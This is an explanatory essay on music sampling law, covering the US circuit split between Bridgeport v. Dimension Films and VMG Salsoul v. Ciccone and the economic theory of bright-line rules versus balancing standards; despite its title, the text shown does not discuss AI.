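# Bright-line rules and balancing tests: what music sampling law teaches about writing AI deployment obligations

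## Sampling, the two copyrights in a record, and what separates a rule from a standard

Sampling means copying actual sounds from an existing recording into a new one. The sound may be a drum break, a guitar riff, a shout or a single chord on trumpets, and the musician usually alters it. Composers in France were splicing and looping taped sounds in the 1940s. The makers of the Fairlight CMI, an early digital synthesizer, coined the word "sampling" in the late 1970s for one of its features. Hip-hop producers of the 1980s built a genre on the technique, mostly using funk and soul records, and pop and dance producers later adopted it. In one week of August 2022, half the singles in the British top ten used samples.

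Most of those source recordings belong to somebody. Since 1991 courts have dealt with short samples in three ways. Under a fixed rule, every sample needs a licence. Under a threshold test, copying too slight for an audience to notice needs no licence. Under balancing tests, such as fair use in the United States and pastiche in Europe, a court weighs several considerations after the record is released. The same second of sound can be lawful under one test and unlawful under another, so sampling is a good place to study how a strict rule affects the people bound by it and how they behave under a more flexible standard.

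### What a sampler does

A sampler is an instrument, or nowadays a program, that turns a sound into a list of numbers by measuring the sound wave many thousands of times a second. Everything a producer then does to the sound is editing or arithmetic on that list. The E-mu SP-1200, a sampling drum machine released in 1987 and common in the hip-hop of the following years, took 26,040 measurements a second and stored each as one of 4,096 possible levels. Its memory held ten seconds of sound, or roughly 260,000 numbers.

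Playing the list again as soon as it ends makes a loop. Playing it faster raises the pitch and shortens the sound. Raising the pitch by one half step, the distance between neighbouring piano keys, requires playing it about 6% faster. (Later software can change pitch and length separately.) Both looping and pitch change feature in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*, the 2005 case that produced the rule that every sample needs a licence. According to an expert witness in the court's opinion, which Charles Cronin reprints with a critical comment, the makers of the rap song "100 Miles and Runnin'" took two seconds of a four-second guitar riff, lowered the pitch and looped it to fill 16 beats. The looped passage appears five times in the song.

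Layering other sounds over a sample makes it even harder to hear. In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), Judge Graber described how, according to the plaintiff's experts, the producer of Madonna's "Vogue" altered a 0.23-second horn chord. The defendants denied sampling anything. On the experts' account, the producer filtered out the other instruments, moved the chord up a half step, trimmed it and added effects. Then he duplicated it, shortened one of the copies to make a double hit, and added many other instruments over it. If so, the new record contains audio data derived from the old one, but a listener might not be able to hear it.

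Sampling gets confused with several related practices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More* defines a remix as a new version of an existing recording, made by adding, changing or removing sounds. A mashup combines samples from two or more recordings. Both reuse existing audio, whereas a cover is a new recording of an existing song. An interpolation is also newly recorded, but the musicians replay only a passage of the older song and build a new song around it, as Ariana Grande's "7 Rings" does with "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music*. A good interpolation can be hard to tell from a sample by ear, but the law treats them very differently because every record of a song contains two separate works, the song and the recording of it.

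### One song, two copyrights

The composition copyright covers the written music and words, and the sound recording copyright covers one particular set of recorded sounds. They start with different people. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, the author of a composition is generally the composer and any lyricist, while the author of a recording is the performer, the record producer who captures and processes the sounds, or both. Contracts then very often give a music publisher control of the composition and a record label control of the recording.

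Suzanne Vega's "Tom's Diner" is a useful example because it has been through nearly every kind of reuse. Vega wrote it in the early 1980s and sang it without accompaniment on her 1987 album *Solitude Standing*. Writing the song created one work and recording it created another, and the two have had different owners. "I own the songs, but not the recordings of the hits," Vega said in Newsday's *Suzanne Vega brings her songs to Staller Center*. She explained in American Songwriter's *Suzanne Vega* that the labels A&M and Blue Note own the original recordings of her catalogue.

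In 1990 two English producers calling themselves DNA put Suzanne Vega's vocal over a dance beat from the group Soul II Soul, without asking anyone's permission. Their sampler couldn't hold a whole song, so they cut the vocal into little bits, as one of them recalls in MusicRadar's *I kept it a cappella and began to sing it this way*. In American terms, the remix used A&M's recording, because it copied the vocal from the album, and Vega's composition, because she was singing her own tune and words. The borrowed beat came with two copyrights of its own. A&M threatened to sue, according to The Independent's *Story of the Song*, and then negotiated. Vega liked the remix, the label released it officially, and it reached number two in Britain and number five in the United States.

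In 2014, the rock band Fall Out Boy interpolated "Tom's Diner" in their single "Centuries", whose credits list Vega among the songwriters. Another singer recorded the passage afresh, so the single used the composition but not A&M's recording. The same is true of the cover that two German bands, AnnenMayKantereit and Giant Rooks, recorded in 2019.

Vega has used the division herself. From 2010 she re-recorded much of her catalogue, "Tom's Diner" included, on a label of her own. When the interviewer in SuperDeluxeEdition's *Close Up with Suzanne Vega* compared the two versions of her other big hit, "Luka", on Spotify, the original had 40 million plays and the new one 25 million. As owner of the label she gets a much larger share of the income from the new one, perhaps up to 60%, though she admitted she was unsure of the figure. The old recording gave A&M no power to stop this. (Recording contracts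 often bar an artist from re-recording for some years, but that is a promise between two parties and binds nobody else.)

Getting permission to use a sample is called clearance. It usually takes two licences, one from the owner of the recording and one from the owner of the composition, and either owner can refuse. An artist who buys a beat may also need to clear the samples in it. Lil Nas X paid $30 in an online store for the beat of "Old Town Road". The beat's producer, YoungKio, had made it from a Nine Inch Nails track, so the song also needed a licence for that sample. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that sellers of beats have not always cleared the samples in them, and that even when they have, their agreement may not cover the buyer.

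Covers are easier to license than samples because American law provides a statutory licence for covers of most songs already released on record, but none for samples. A musician who follows the legal requirements and pays the set royalty may record a cover without the song owner's permission.

### What the statute gives a recording's owner, and where it stops

The rights that licences are about come from a short list in the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to do, or to let others do, the following:

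- copy the work;
- make derivative works, that is, new works based on it;
- distribute copies to the public;
- perform it in public;
- display it in public;
- for sound recordings, perform it by digital audio transmission, which in practice mostly means streaming.

The list opens with the words "subject to sections 107 through 122", and those sections hold the exceptions. Fair use is in section 107.

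The owner of a recording has fewer exclusive rights than the owner of a composition. Under Section 114(a), those rights cover copying, derivative works, distribution and public performance by digital audio transmission, but not public performance in general. An FM station that broadcasts "Tom's Diner" therefore needs a licence for the song but none for the recording. Congress first gave recordings federal copyright in 1971, for those made from February 15, 1972 onwards, and did not cover older ones until 2018, according to the University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings*.

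Section 114(b) then narrows the first two rights on the list. The right to copy a recording covers only copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds". The right to make derivative works covers only works in which those actual sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality". Neither right extends to a recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the old ones. "Fixation" means capturing sound on a tape or in a file, so a record made only of newly played sounds does not infringe the older recording. A singer with permission to use the composition could imitate every breath of Vega's 1987 vocal, and A&M would have no claim under its recording copyright.

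Infringement of the copyright in a composition depends mainly on likeness, so a songwriter who never touched the old tape can still infringe by borrowing too much of the tune. Infringement of the copyright in a recording depends first on where the sounds came from. A perfect imitation doesn't infringe that copyright, but a sample that nobody would recognise might.

It is only a candidate, though, because of the word "entirely". If the experts were right, "Vogue" was almost all new sound with a quarter-second of old sound in it. Such a record does not consist "entirely" of independent sounds, so the safe zone for imitations doesn't cover it. Two courts read the same statutory sentence and disagreed about whether such a record therefore infringes, and both rulings stand. The court in *Bridgeport* concluded that it does. The court in *VMG Salsoul* concluded that it doesn't, and that trivial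 copying of a recording is no more an infringement than trivial copying of any other work.

### How two opposite rules can both be the law

Copyright in the United States is federal law, so the text is the same in every state. Federal trial courts apply it first, and the losing side can appeal to the court of appeals for its region, called a circuit. There are twelve regional circuits, counting the District of Columbia, plus a thirteenth appeals court for patents and a few other subjects. The Nashville music business is in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The Los Angeles music business is in the Ninth, which covers California and eight other western states.

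When a federal court of appeals interprets a statute, every federal trial court in its circuit must follow that interpretation. Courts in other circuits may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. A disagreement between courts of appeals is called a circuit split, and it lasts until one side changes its position, Congress rewrites the statute, or the Supreme Court takes a case on the question. Fernandez notes in *Tiny Takes, Big Consequences*, a *University of Cincinnati Law Review* article on the sampling split, that the Supreme Court rarely takes copyright cases.

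Songs are usually sold across the country, so the owner of a sampled recording often has some choice about where to sue. A court needs a sufficient connection to the defendant, but selling records in a state helps establish one. A use that a California court would allow can therefore bring liability in Tennessee. Fernandez expects owners to file in the Sixth Circuit where they can, and to use the threat of doing so to get better settlements. Since a label normally sells one version of a song nationwide, a cautious label has a reason to plan for the stricter rule wherever it is based.

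A split between courts of appeals can also affect whether the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. In *VMG Salsoul* the trial court had ordered the plaintiff to pay the defendants' fees. Judge Graber rejected the plaintiff's argument but cancelled that order and sent the question back. The only other court of appeals to consider the point had accepted the argument, so it could not count as unreasonable.

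### Rules, standards, and two questions that are easy to run together

The two circuits disagree about a sentence in a statute, but they also chose different kinds of legal test. Lawyers have names for these.

A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a bright-line rule. It depends on one easily checked fact, and lawmakers set it in advance. A driver can check the speed on the dashboard and a police officer can check it with a radar gun, and neither has to know why the limit is 65. "Drive safely" is a standard. Courts work out what it requires case by case, after the event. If someone crashes on a wet road at dusk with worn tyres, a court then decides what driving safely required in those conditions.

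Sampling law has both a rule and a standard. "Get a license or do not sample", the best-known line of the *Bridgeport* opinion, is a bright-line rule because a producer knows whether the sound came from someone else's record and whether there is a licence. Asking whether an average audience would recognise the borrowing is a standard. The producer can guess the answer, but a judge or jury decides it later, after listening to both songs.

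Standards differ in how much a court must consider. Under a threshold test, the court answers one question. In sampling, that question is whether the copying is *de minimis*, meaning too trivial for the law to act on. Under a balancing test, the court weighs several factors against each other, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another. American fair use is an example. Courts look at the purpose of the new use, the nature of the old work, how much the user took, and the effect on the old work's market. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, no formula guarantees that a use is fair. The office rejects as false musicians' long-held belief that copying seven seconds or less is always fair use, which would be a bright-line rule.

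Legal tests differ in whether their content is settled before or after people act, and in how complicated they are. All four combinations exist, although people tend to assume that rules are simple and standards complicated. A highway authority could publish separate speed limits for cars, buses and loaded trucks, for rain and for school hours. A driver might need ten minutes with the table to find the right limit, but it would still be fixed before the journey started. Whether a driver was going too fast for the conditions is a single question, but nobody can answer it with certainty in advance.

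The statutory licence for covers is a complicated rule, with detailed provisions on who qualifies and what they pay. It also contains a small standard, since the new arrangement must not change the "fundamental character" of the song, and no table can define in advance which changes do that. The de minimis test is simple to state, but courts settle what it requires only after the producer has used the sample. Separating a test's complexity from the timing of its application helps identify why it is unpredictable. If producers can't predict how a de minimis case will come out, the cause is that the answer is settled late, and shortening the test would not help because it already consists of only one question.

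The Ninth Circuit did no balancing in the "Vogue" case, so the American split is not between a bright line and a balancing test, as it is commonly described. Judge Graber mentioned how short the horn chord was, how seldom it occurred and how much the producer had altered it, but only as evidence of whether listeners would recognise it. The court did not weigh the artistic value of "Vogue" against the loss to the older song's owner. That weighing belongs to fair use, a separate defence available in both circuits. Cronin notes that, after a rehearing, the *Bridgeport* court itself left the defendants free to raise it. A musician who samples without a licence in Tennessee therefore cannot argue that the copying was de minimis, but can still argue fair use.

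When judges make a rule, it can come after the conduct they apply it to. The film company in *Bridgeport* released its movie in May 1998, but the appeals court did not announce until September 2004 that every sample needs a licence. Only later samplers could read the rule before acting, and the table below takes their point of view. The table's last entry, pastiche, is an exception in European copyright law for new works that borrow recognisably from older ones.

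| Test | When its content gets settled | Simple or complex | What a case turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample needs a licence (Sixth Circuit) | Before the act | Simple | Whether the record contains copied sound without a licence |
| De minimis (Ninth Circuit) | After the act | Simple | Whether an average audience would recognise the copying |
| Fair use (United States) | After the act | Complex | Purpose, nature of the old work, amount taken, market effect |
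| Pastiche (European Union) | After the act | Complex | How the new work uses the old one, set against the owner's interests |

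## What economic theory predicts about rules and standards

Economists compare rules and standards by their costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases the comparison on when someone works out what the law requires in a particular situation. Lawmakers who write a rule do this work once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, a lawyer has to predict the answer each time a client asks, and a court has to decide it each time a dispute reaches trial. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, so it is cheaper overall when similar cases are frequent.

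### When a rule is worth writing

Either kind of law costs its drafting plus the cost of one application times the number of applications. Comparing the two totals shows that a rule is cheaper when

number of cases > extra drafting cost ÷ saving per case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that legislators want to settle which samples need a licence. A detailed rule would cost $2.1 million in hearings, studies and drafting, and a one-line standard would cost $100,000. A producer pays a lawyer $300 to look up the answer under the rule, or $2,300 to predict what a court would decide under the standard. The rule costs $2 million more to write and saves $2,000 each time it is applied, so it pays for itself after 1,000 applications. That takes about ten weeks if producers face the question 5,000 times a year, but fifty years if the question concerns an odd practice that comes up 20 times a year and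 may have disappeared by then.

"Cases" here include every occasion on which someone applies the law, not just lawsuits. A producer who asks a lawyer about a drum break is applying the law, and so is a label executive who decides without asking anyone. Kaplow also expects people to be more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because they can find out what a rule requires before they act.

The inequality assumes that a standard costs the same every time it is applied, which is often wrong because courts follow earlier decisions. Suppose 200 producers each pay $2,300 for advice, and then one of them goes to court, at a total cost of $600,000. If the ruling settles the question so that later producers need only the $300 lookup, the standard has cost an extra $400,000 in advice and $600,000 in litigation. That is half of what the legislators would have spent on extra drafting, regardless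 of how many producers come later. So a standard can cost less than a rule even for a common question, provided the first ruling answers it for everyone else. But a ruling that nobody would recognise 0.23 seconds of horns gives the next producer little guidance about two seconds of guitar.

The calculation also depends on the rule giving the same answers as the standard, and a rule that is easy to draft won't. "Get a license or do not sample" was easy to draft because the judges made everything depend on one fact, but the facts they left out will matter to somebody. If the purpose is to stop people taking the value of a recording without paying, the rule is over-inclusive when it requires a license for a quarter-second chord that no listener notices and that takes no sales from the owner. It is under-inclusive when it lets a band replay a famous record note for note and sell the imitation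 to an advertiser who would otherwise have licensed the original recording.

Some misfit of this kind is unavoidable, because a rule that a producer can check in a minute looks at one fact and ignores the others. In the invented example, suppose that the simple rule cost no more to draft than the standard. Suppose also that it wrongly stops one in five of all samples, which the standard would have allowed, and that each of those was worth $5,000 more to the musician than it would have cost the owner. Misfit then costs $1,000 per case on average, which is less than the $2,000 saved on advice, so the rule is the better choice from the first case. If the rule instead wrongly stops half of all samples, misfit costs $2,500 per case. That is $500 more than the rule saves, so applying it to more cases only adds to the loss.

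A licensing rule can allow harmless samples that a flat ban would block, because the record's owner can sell permission. Such a sample is lost only if the deal fails or costs more than the sample is worth.

Lawmakers can also make a rule fit better by adding conditions, but they have to draft every condition in advance, including those for situations that never arise. A court applying a standard deals only with situations that have arisen, so rules tend to be simpler than standards. Kaplow separates when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. This distinction is useful because critics often compare a crude rule with a detailed standard and blame the rule's poor fit on its being fixed in advance. A crude standard also fits badly. For example, the Ninth Circuit's test does not consider money, so a producer can fail it by sampling one famous second of a record that shops stopped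 selling forty years ago.

### How vague law changes what people do

Vague legal standards don't reliably make everyone cautious, and a court's errors in opposite directions don't reliably cancel out. Calfee and Craswell (1985) explained why in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. The people in its model care only about expected profit, so the results don't depend on aversion to risk. Later economists cite the journal article that followed, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

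Suppose a producer is deciding how long a sample to use, again with invented numbers. Each tenth of a second costs the recording's owner $100. The best length for the two sides combined is four seconds, because at that point another tenth is also worth about $100 to the producer. A producer who loses in court pays for the whole harm, which is $4,000 for four seconds. The producer doesn't know where the court will draw the line, but puts the chance of losing at 50% for a four-second sample and thinks each further tenth adds one percentage point.

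Adding a tenth of a second raises expected damages by $50, because the producer has an even chance of paying for the extra $100 of harm. It also adds $40, because the chance of paying for the original four seconds rises by one percentage point. The total is about $90, less than the extra sound is worth, so the producer samples too much. If each tenth raised the chance by two points instead, the total would be about $130, and the producer would cut the sample below four seconds.

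In Calfee and Craswell's notation, the gain from going a little beyond the best point is

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

where F is the chance of losing in court, L is the harm, and F′ and L′ are the rates at which each grows. A positive result means that people go too far, and a negative one that they hold back too much. The chance of escaping altogether, 1 − F, encourages them. The prospect of paying for everything because of one small step, F′ × L, holds them back. With a very vague standard, a small step barely changes the odds, so F′ is low and people have little reason to be careful. Excessive caution is likelier when people can roughly predict where the line is but not exactly, because each step back then buys a lot of safety.

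The caution also depends on the penalty for a slight breach. If losing defendants paid only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, they would pay almost nothing for a slight breach, and in the model vagueness would then lead only to too little compliance. American copyright law can be much harsher, since a court may order a whole record off sale because of a sample lasting a fraction of a second. Calfee and Craswell also describe a plausible case in which the errors do not cancel out, and people hold back too much even though the possible standards are spread evenly around the right one.

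Their equations leave out legal fees, which can matter more than anything they include. Suppose a lawyer estimates that a musician has an 80% chance of winning under the Ninth Circuit's test. The owner offers a licence for $10,000. Defending a suit to the end would cost $150,000, and losing would add $50,000 in damages. (These figures are invented too.) If the owner sues, the musician's expected cost is $150,000 plus 20% of $50,000, or $160,000. The licence costs less than the risk of a suit if the chance of being sued is above 6.25%, which is $10,000 divided by $160,000.

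Better odds of winning barely change this. Even with a 99% chance of winning, the expected cost of a suit is $150,500, and the licence is worth buying if the chance of a suit is above about 6.6%. Recovering legal fees would help more. If every winning defendant recovered them, a musician with a 20% chance of losing $200,000 would face an expected cost of $40,000, and the licence would be worth buying only if the chance of a suit were above 25%. But American judges have discretion over fees, as the defendants in the "Vogue" case found.

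The calculation is weakest in assuming that the owner's threat to sue is believable. An owner who also spends $150,000 to take the case to judgment has a 20% chance of winning $50,000, which is worth $10,000, so suing over one sample would lose money on average. The threat becomes believable if the owner expects an early settlement, wants a reputation for suing, or can spread the cost over many claims, as Bridgeport Music could with its hundreds. A musician therefore has more to fear from the owner of a large catalogue than from someone who owns one record.

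### Uncertainty as a bargaining tool

Economists usually argue that clear rights help people make deals, because a buyer then knows whom to pay. Johnston (1995), in *Bargaining under Rules versus Standards*, found that an uncertain right can work better when two parties bargain over an activity that harms one of them and they lack full information about each other. A rule settles in advance which of them holds the right, while a balancing test leaves a court to decide afterwards by weighing the value of the activity against the harm.

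Suppose a sample would cost the owner $3,000 and is worth either $20,000 or $8,000 to the producer, and only the producer knows which. Under a rule that every sample needs a licence, the owner can ask for $18,000 and wait. If the producer refuses, the sample may be worth only $8,000 to them, or they may be bluffing. Waiting helps the owner tell which, because a producer with the $20,000 use loses more from delay, but the release date may pass in the meantime.

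Under a balancing test, the producer can threaten to release the record without permission and defend it in court. The defence is stronger for more valuable uses, so the threat can separate them from less valuable ones, as delay did before. Johnston shows that the two sides may then agree at once. This works in his model only if the court sometimes makes mistakes. Roughly, the chance of a mistake creates a risk that both sides would pay to avoid, while a court that never made mistakes would allow both uses, since each is worth more than $3,000, and the producer would have no reason to pay.

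In sampling, this argument fits fair use better than the *de minimis* test, which involves no weighing. It also assumes that the producer can afford to litigate. A musician who would buy a $10,000 licence to avoid $150,000 in legal fees cannot make the threat Johnston describes, and the owner probably knows it.

### Why clear rules blur and vague ones harden

The models so far assume that a rule does not turn into a standard over time. The property law scholar Carol Rose argued in her 1988 essay "Crystals and Mud in Property Law" that the field keeps moving back and forth between clear rules (crystals) and vague ones (mud). A version of the essay appears in *Property and Persuasion* (Rose, 1994). The essay's best example is the mortgage.

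Early English mortgages worked like pawnshop loans. The borrower transferred land to the lender and got it back by repaying on an agreed day. A borrower who missed the day lost the land, whatever the excuse. The fifteenth-century writer Thomas Littleton advised borrowers to specify a place for repayment as well, and Rose imagines a lender hiding in the woods until the day was over. By the eighteenth century, the equity courts, which could soften strict legal rules, regularly gave late borrowers more time.

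Lenders then wrote side agreements in which borrowers gave up that protection, and in 1878 the United States Supreme Court refused to enforce them. Sellers also got around the protection by selling land in instalments and keeping the title until the buyer had met the terms. California courts held buyers to such contracts in the 1890s, but by the 1960s they were changing their minds. In the case that completed the change, an elderly woman had stopped paying because she wrongly thought that the seller was cheating her, and the California Supreme Court decided to treat these contracts as mortgages in disguise.

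Rose explains the pattern partly by who is considering the rule and when. Legislators and people signing contracts look ahead, and they want everyone to know their rights and obligations. Judges see the case after it has gone wrong, when a particular person is about to lose a farm over a late payment. They make exceptions when the loss is far out of proportion to the lapse. Clear rules also attract people who hope the other side will make a mistake, like Littleton's lender, and judges dislike helping them.

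Vague law becomes more predictable because people who have to work with it can't wait for a judge to settle each question. American land records once aimed at a simple rule, that the first buyer to register owned the land. Courts and legislatures then began to protect earlier buyers who had not registered, if the later buyer should have known about them. In one case, a court thought that manure on the land should have prompted questions. Title insurers and specialist lawyers responded by building private archives, which restored much of the certainty that the public records had lost. Shared habits can also make vague law predictable. Rose notes that American commercial law treats the vague-sounding phrase "commercial reasonableness" as more predictable for businesspeople than some of the exact rules of contract.

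Rose also considers a simpler theory from the legal scholar Thomas Merrill, that law uses strict rules where making a deal is easy and discretion where it is hard. On that theory, a strict rule suits a single loop, which has only one recording owner and one song owner to ask, while a court's judgement suits a track made from a hundred fragments, which might need two hundred licences. She objects that mortgages and house sales have only two parties, yet the law on them still became vague.

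She argues that the choice of test matters least between people who expect to keep dealing with each other, because they adjust their terms whatever the law provides. Record labels and music publishers have that kind of relationship. An unknown producer and the owner of a large catalogue usually don't, so newcomers have the most at stake in which test courts choose.

### Objections to the contrast

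A rule can be as uncertain as a standard until someone interprets it, as the dispute over the word "entirely" in Section 114(b) illustrates. A rule also doesn't help people who don't know it, or who follow one that doesn't exist, like the musicians who believed they could sample seven seconds without permission. Fewer people will learn a rule that is long and full of exceptions. Precedent and trade custom, meanwhile, make standards more definite. Rules and standards therefore differ in degree rather than in kind, but they do still differ. After 2005, a producer in Nashville had a much firmer answer about an unlicensed sample than one in Los Angeles, where no court of appeals ruled on the point until 2016.

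A more radical reply is that some vagueness is useful. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, start from the fact that taking care is easier for some people than for others. Under a known standard set for the average person, people with different abilities all do exactly what it takes to avoid liability. If they are unsure where the line is, no single level of effort guarantees that they avoid liability, and people who find care easier take more of it. Calfee and Craswell showed that vagueness distorts an average person's choice, but it can also improve how levels of care vary across a population with different abilities.

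Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that people judge what is reasonable partly from their own circumstances. The easier someone finds it to take precautions, the more they will assume the law requires, which is roughly how an ideal law would vary its requirements. This works only where a person's own situation indicates what the law requires, so it suits a duty of reasonable care much better than a question about what audiences recognise. A producer who knows a thousand funk records by heart would tend to overestimate how easily other people recognise a sample, and so buy licences that the law doesn't require.

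Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that the effect of uncertainty on firms depends on enforcement. More uncertainty about the law or the facts harms firms when larger breaches are more likely to be penalized. The effect of a vague rule on samplers therefore depends largely on whom copyright owners sue. If owners sue over the longest and most obvious samples, vagueness harms producers in the way the paper describes. If they sue over the best-selling records, a producer's risk depends more on how well the record sells than on how much the producer took.

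### Five predictions

Applied to sampling, these arguments lead to predictions that the history of the practice could contradict.

1. Where similar samples come up often, fixed terms replace case-by-case judgement, whether courts, legislators or the music business supply them. Decades of frequent disputes without settled guidance would count against Kaplow's account.
2. A rule that every sample needs a licence stops some samples that do the owners no harm. It also pushes musicians towards methods that the rule leaves free, above all replaying the old part.
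3. Musicians whose records are likely to attract a suit buy licences even for samples they could probably defend, and obscure musicians often skip the licence under any test. A court that adopts a more lenient test should therefore change practice less than the wording of its ruling suggests.
4. A balancing test gets better terms for samplers who can pay for a defence, and does little for those who can't.
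5. Courts make exceptions to a strict rule where a trivial sample threatens a ruinous loss, while labels and insurers turn vague tests into house rules of their own, usually stricter than the law.

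## The rule that every sample needs a licence

In December 1991, an American judge first applied the rule that every sample needs a licence. No court gave detailed reasons for it until almost thirteen years later.

### "Thou shalt not steal"

The 1991 case, Judge Duffy's *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records*, concerned the rapper Biz Markie's song "Alone Again", which used three words and part of the recorded music from Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". Biz Markie's lawyers wrote to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, to ask for permission, and enclosed a tape. O'Sullivan refused, and the record company Cold Chillin' released the album without his consent.

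Kevin Thomas Duffy, a federal trial judge in New York, opened his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal" and cited Exodus in a footnote. The defendants admitted using the recording, so he wrote that the only issue seemed to be who owned the copyrights. He decided that the plaintiff did, and the defendants' request for permission persuaded him most, since he thought nobody would agree to pay for material without a valid copyright. He granted a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continues, and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal charges.

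Judge Duffy never asked whether three words and a repeated accompaniment were enough to infringe. Cronin objects that asking for permission doesn't prove that a copyright is valid, and that going ahead without it doesn't prove infringement. Treating the request as an admission also leaves a musician who asks and is refused worse off in court than one who never asked. In *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, Falstrom (1994) criticised the judge for making a harsh rule without reasoning or precedent, and wanted guidelines that performers could rely on.

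Even the court that later adopted the same rule declined to rely on this ruling. It noted that a trial court's opinion does not bind other courts, and that Judge Duffy had not said which of the two copyrights he meant or given any analysis. It added that requests for licences still rose significantly after the ruling.

### One guitar chord among 476 lawsuits

The Sixth Circuit gave the reasons in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005). In May 2001, four related companies filed a single complaint in Tennessee, with nearly 500 counts against about 800 defendants. Bridgeport Music and Southfield Music were publishers, and Westbound Records and Nine Records were labels. The complaint ran to 1,077 pages, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Sixth Circuit Eschews Use of Substantial Similarity, De Minimis and Originality Analyses* (2004). The trial court thought the defendants included almost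 everyone involved in making urban music. In August it split the complaint into 476 actions, based on which new work had allegedly infringed.

One of those actions concerned a two-second guitar sample in "100 Miles and Runnin'" by the rap group N.W.A. The sample came from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", which opens with a three-note chord played one note at a time. N.W.A. lowered its pitch and looped it. The loop appears five times for about seven seconds each, or roughly 35 seconds of a song of about four and a half minutes. No Limit Films used N.W.A.'s song in the soundtrack of the comedy *I Got the Hook Up*.

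Most of the lawsuit ended early. Miramax and Dimension Films, the company in the case's title, settled in 2002. Southfield and Nine Records conceded that they owned no rights in the songs. Bridgeport claimed the composition, but in 1998 it had licensed the sample to two of the original owners of "100 Miles" and their licensees, and No Limit had an oral licence to use the song. That left Westbound, which claimed the recording copyright.

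The trial judge, Thomas Higgins, listened to both songs and concluded that no reasonable juror would recognise the source without being told, even one who knew the music of Funkadelic's leader, George Clinton. *From Mozart to Hip-Hop* (Brandes, 2007) describes the sound as a high-pitched whirl that builds anticipation in the celebratory original but resembles sirens in N.W.A.'s story of a police chase. Judge Higgins dismissed the claim because the copying was *de minimis*.

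The appeal judges accepted his assessment, writing in their fourth footnote that under his analysis "we would agree with the result he reached". They reversed him because they rejected the test he had applied. The case shows unusually clearly how much the choice of test matters, since the same two seconds were lawful under one test and infringing under the other. If the purpose of the law is to stop borrowing that listeners notice, the new rule was over-inclusive in the case that produced it. To defend the result, the judges had to show that recording copyright has another purpose.

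### Three judges, two opinions

A panel of three judges announced the rule in September 2004. No Limit asked for a rehearing by all the active judges of the court (a rehearing *en banc*), and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the big record labels, supported the request. None of the judges asked for a vote on it, according to Leagle's *Order Granting Panel Rehearing*, and the full court turned it down that December. The three judges on the panel agreed to rehear the sampling question, and in June 2005 they issued an amended opinion with the same result.

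Musicologize's summary, *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2026), wrongly describes the 2005 ruling as "decided en banc", which would mean that the whole court had considered the question. Only three judges did, and one of them, Judith Barzilay, was visiting from the Court of International Trade. Trial courts in the circuit have to follow the ruling either way.

The judges did soften their opinion on rehearing. They had first held that merely recording sounds made the recording original enough for copyright. Proskauer asked whether that would cover a plain recording of a fog horn, or of crickets at night. In the amended opinion, the judges instead accepted Judge Higgins's conclusion that a jury could find this particular use of the chord original.

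### What the word "entirely" does

The judges wrote that their analysis "begins and largely ends" with the statute. They gave great weight to the addition of the word "entirely" to what is now Section 114(b). The 1971 law on recordings had allowed any imitation that "is an independent fixation of other sounds", and Congress added the word when it rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976. The judges inferred from this change that only the owner of a recording may sample it. They also relied on the owner's right to make altered versions of the actual sounds, since a sampler makes such a version.

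The handbook *Kohn on Music Licensing*, which the judges quoted at length, had already read the statute this way. It considered whether courts might excuse a millisecond of sound, or a sample altered beyond recognition, and recommended finding infringement even then, because a strict rule would make disputes cheaper and quicker to resolve.

Proskauer objected that every copyright owner has the exclusive right to make derivative works. Courts have never read that right as forbidding trivial borrowing from a novel or a tune, so it is hard to see why it should forbid it from a recording. The firm also argued that Congress added the words about altered sounds to limit the owner's rights, by making clear that sound-alike records are legal. Galvin, in *A Bright Line at Any Cost*, adds that the ruling protects recordings more strongly than compositions, which Congress did not intend.

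The judges replied that the legislative history was little help because nobody was digitally sampling in 1971. This is a weak answer, because composers had been splicing tape since the 1940s, and how much of a recording people may copy doesn't depend on the machine they use. The change of wording is better evidence for the judges' view. Congress added "entirely", and anyone who rejects their reading, as the Ninth Circuit did in 2016, has to explain what else the word was for.

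### Why a recording should get more protection than a tune

The judges admitted that their reading raised the awkward question of why a musician may take three notes from a composition without infringing, but not three notes from a recording. Besides the statute, they gave several practical reasons for the difference.

One reason the court gave for its rule, "Get a license or do not sample", was ease of enforcement. Three days after the final opinion, the copyright scholar Patry (2005), in *The Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Controversial Sound Recording Opinion*, pointed out that the same argument could apply to anything: "you want to write a book review, get a license". Nearly every ban is easy to enforce, so ease of enforcement can't explain why sampling a recording needs a licence when quoting a book in a review doesn't. The judges' best answer is that a musician who wants a guitar riff can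 legally play it again in a studio. A reviewer who wants to show how an author writes has to use the author's words.

The judges also wrote that "sampling is never accidental", because a sampler knows where the sound came from, whereas a composer may not realise that a melody in their head came from somebody else's song. Brandes questions whether this matters, because infringement doesn't require intent. A court found that a George Harrison song infringed copyright even though he had not copied consciously. Patry adds that people who quote a poem know they are quoting, and that the exception for trivial copying was never meant only for people who copy unknowingly.

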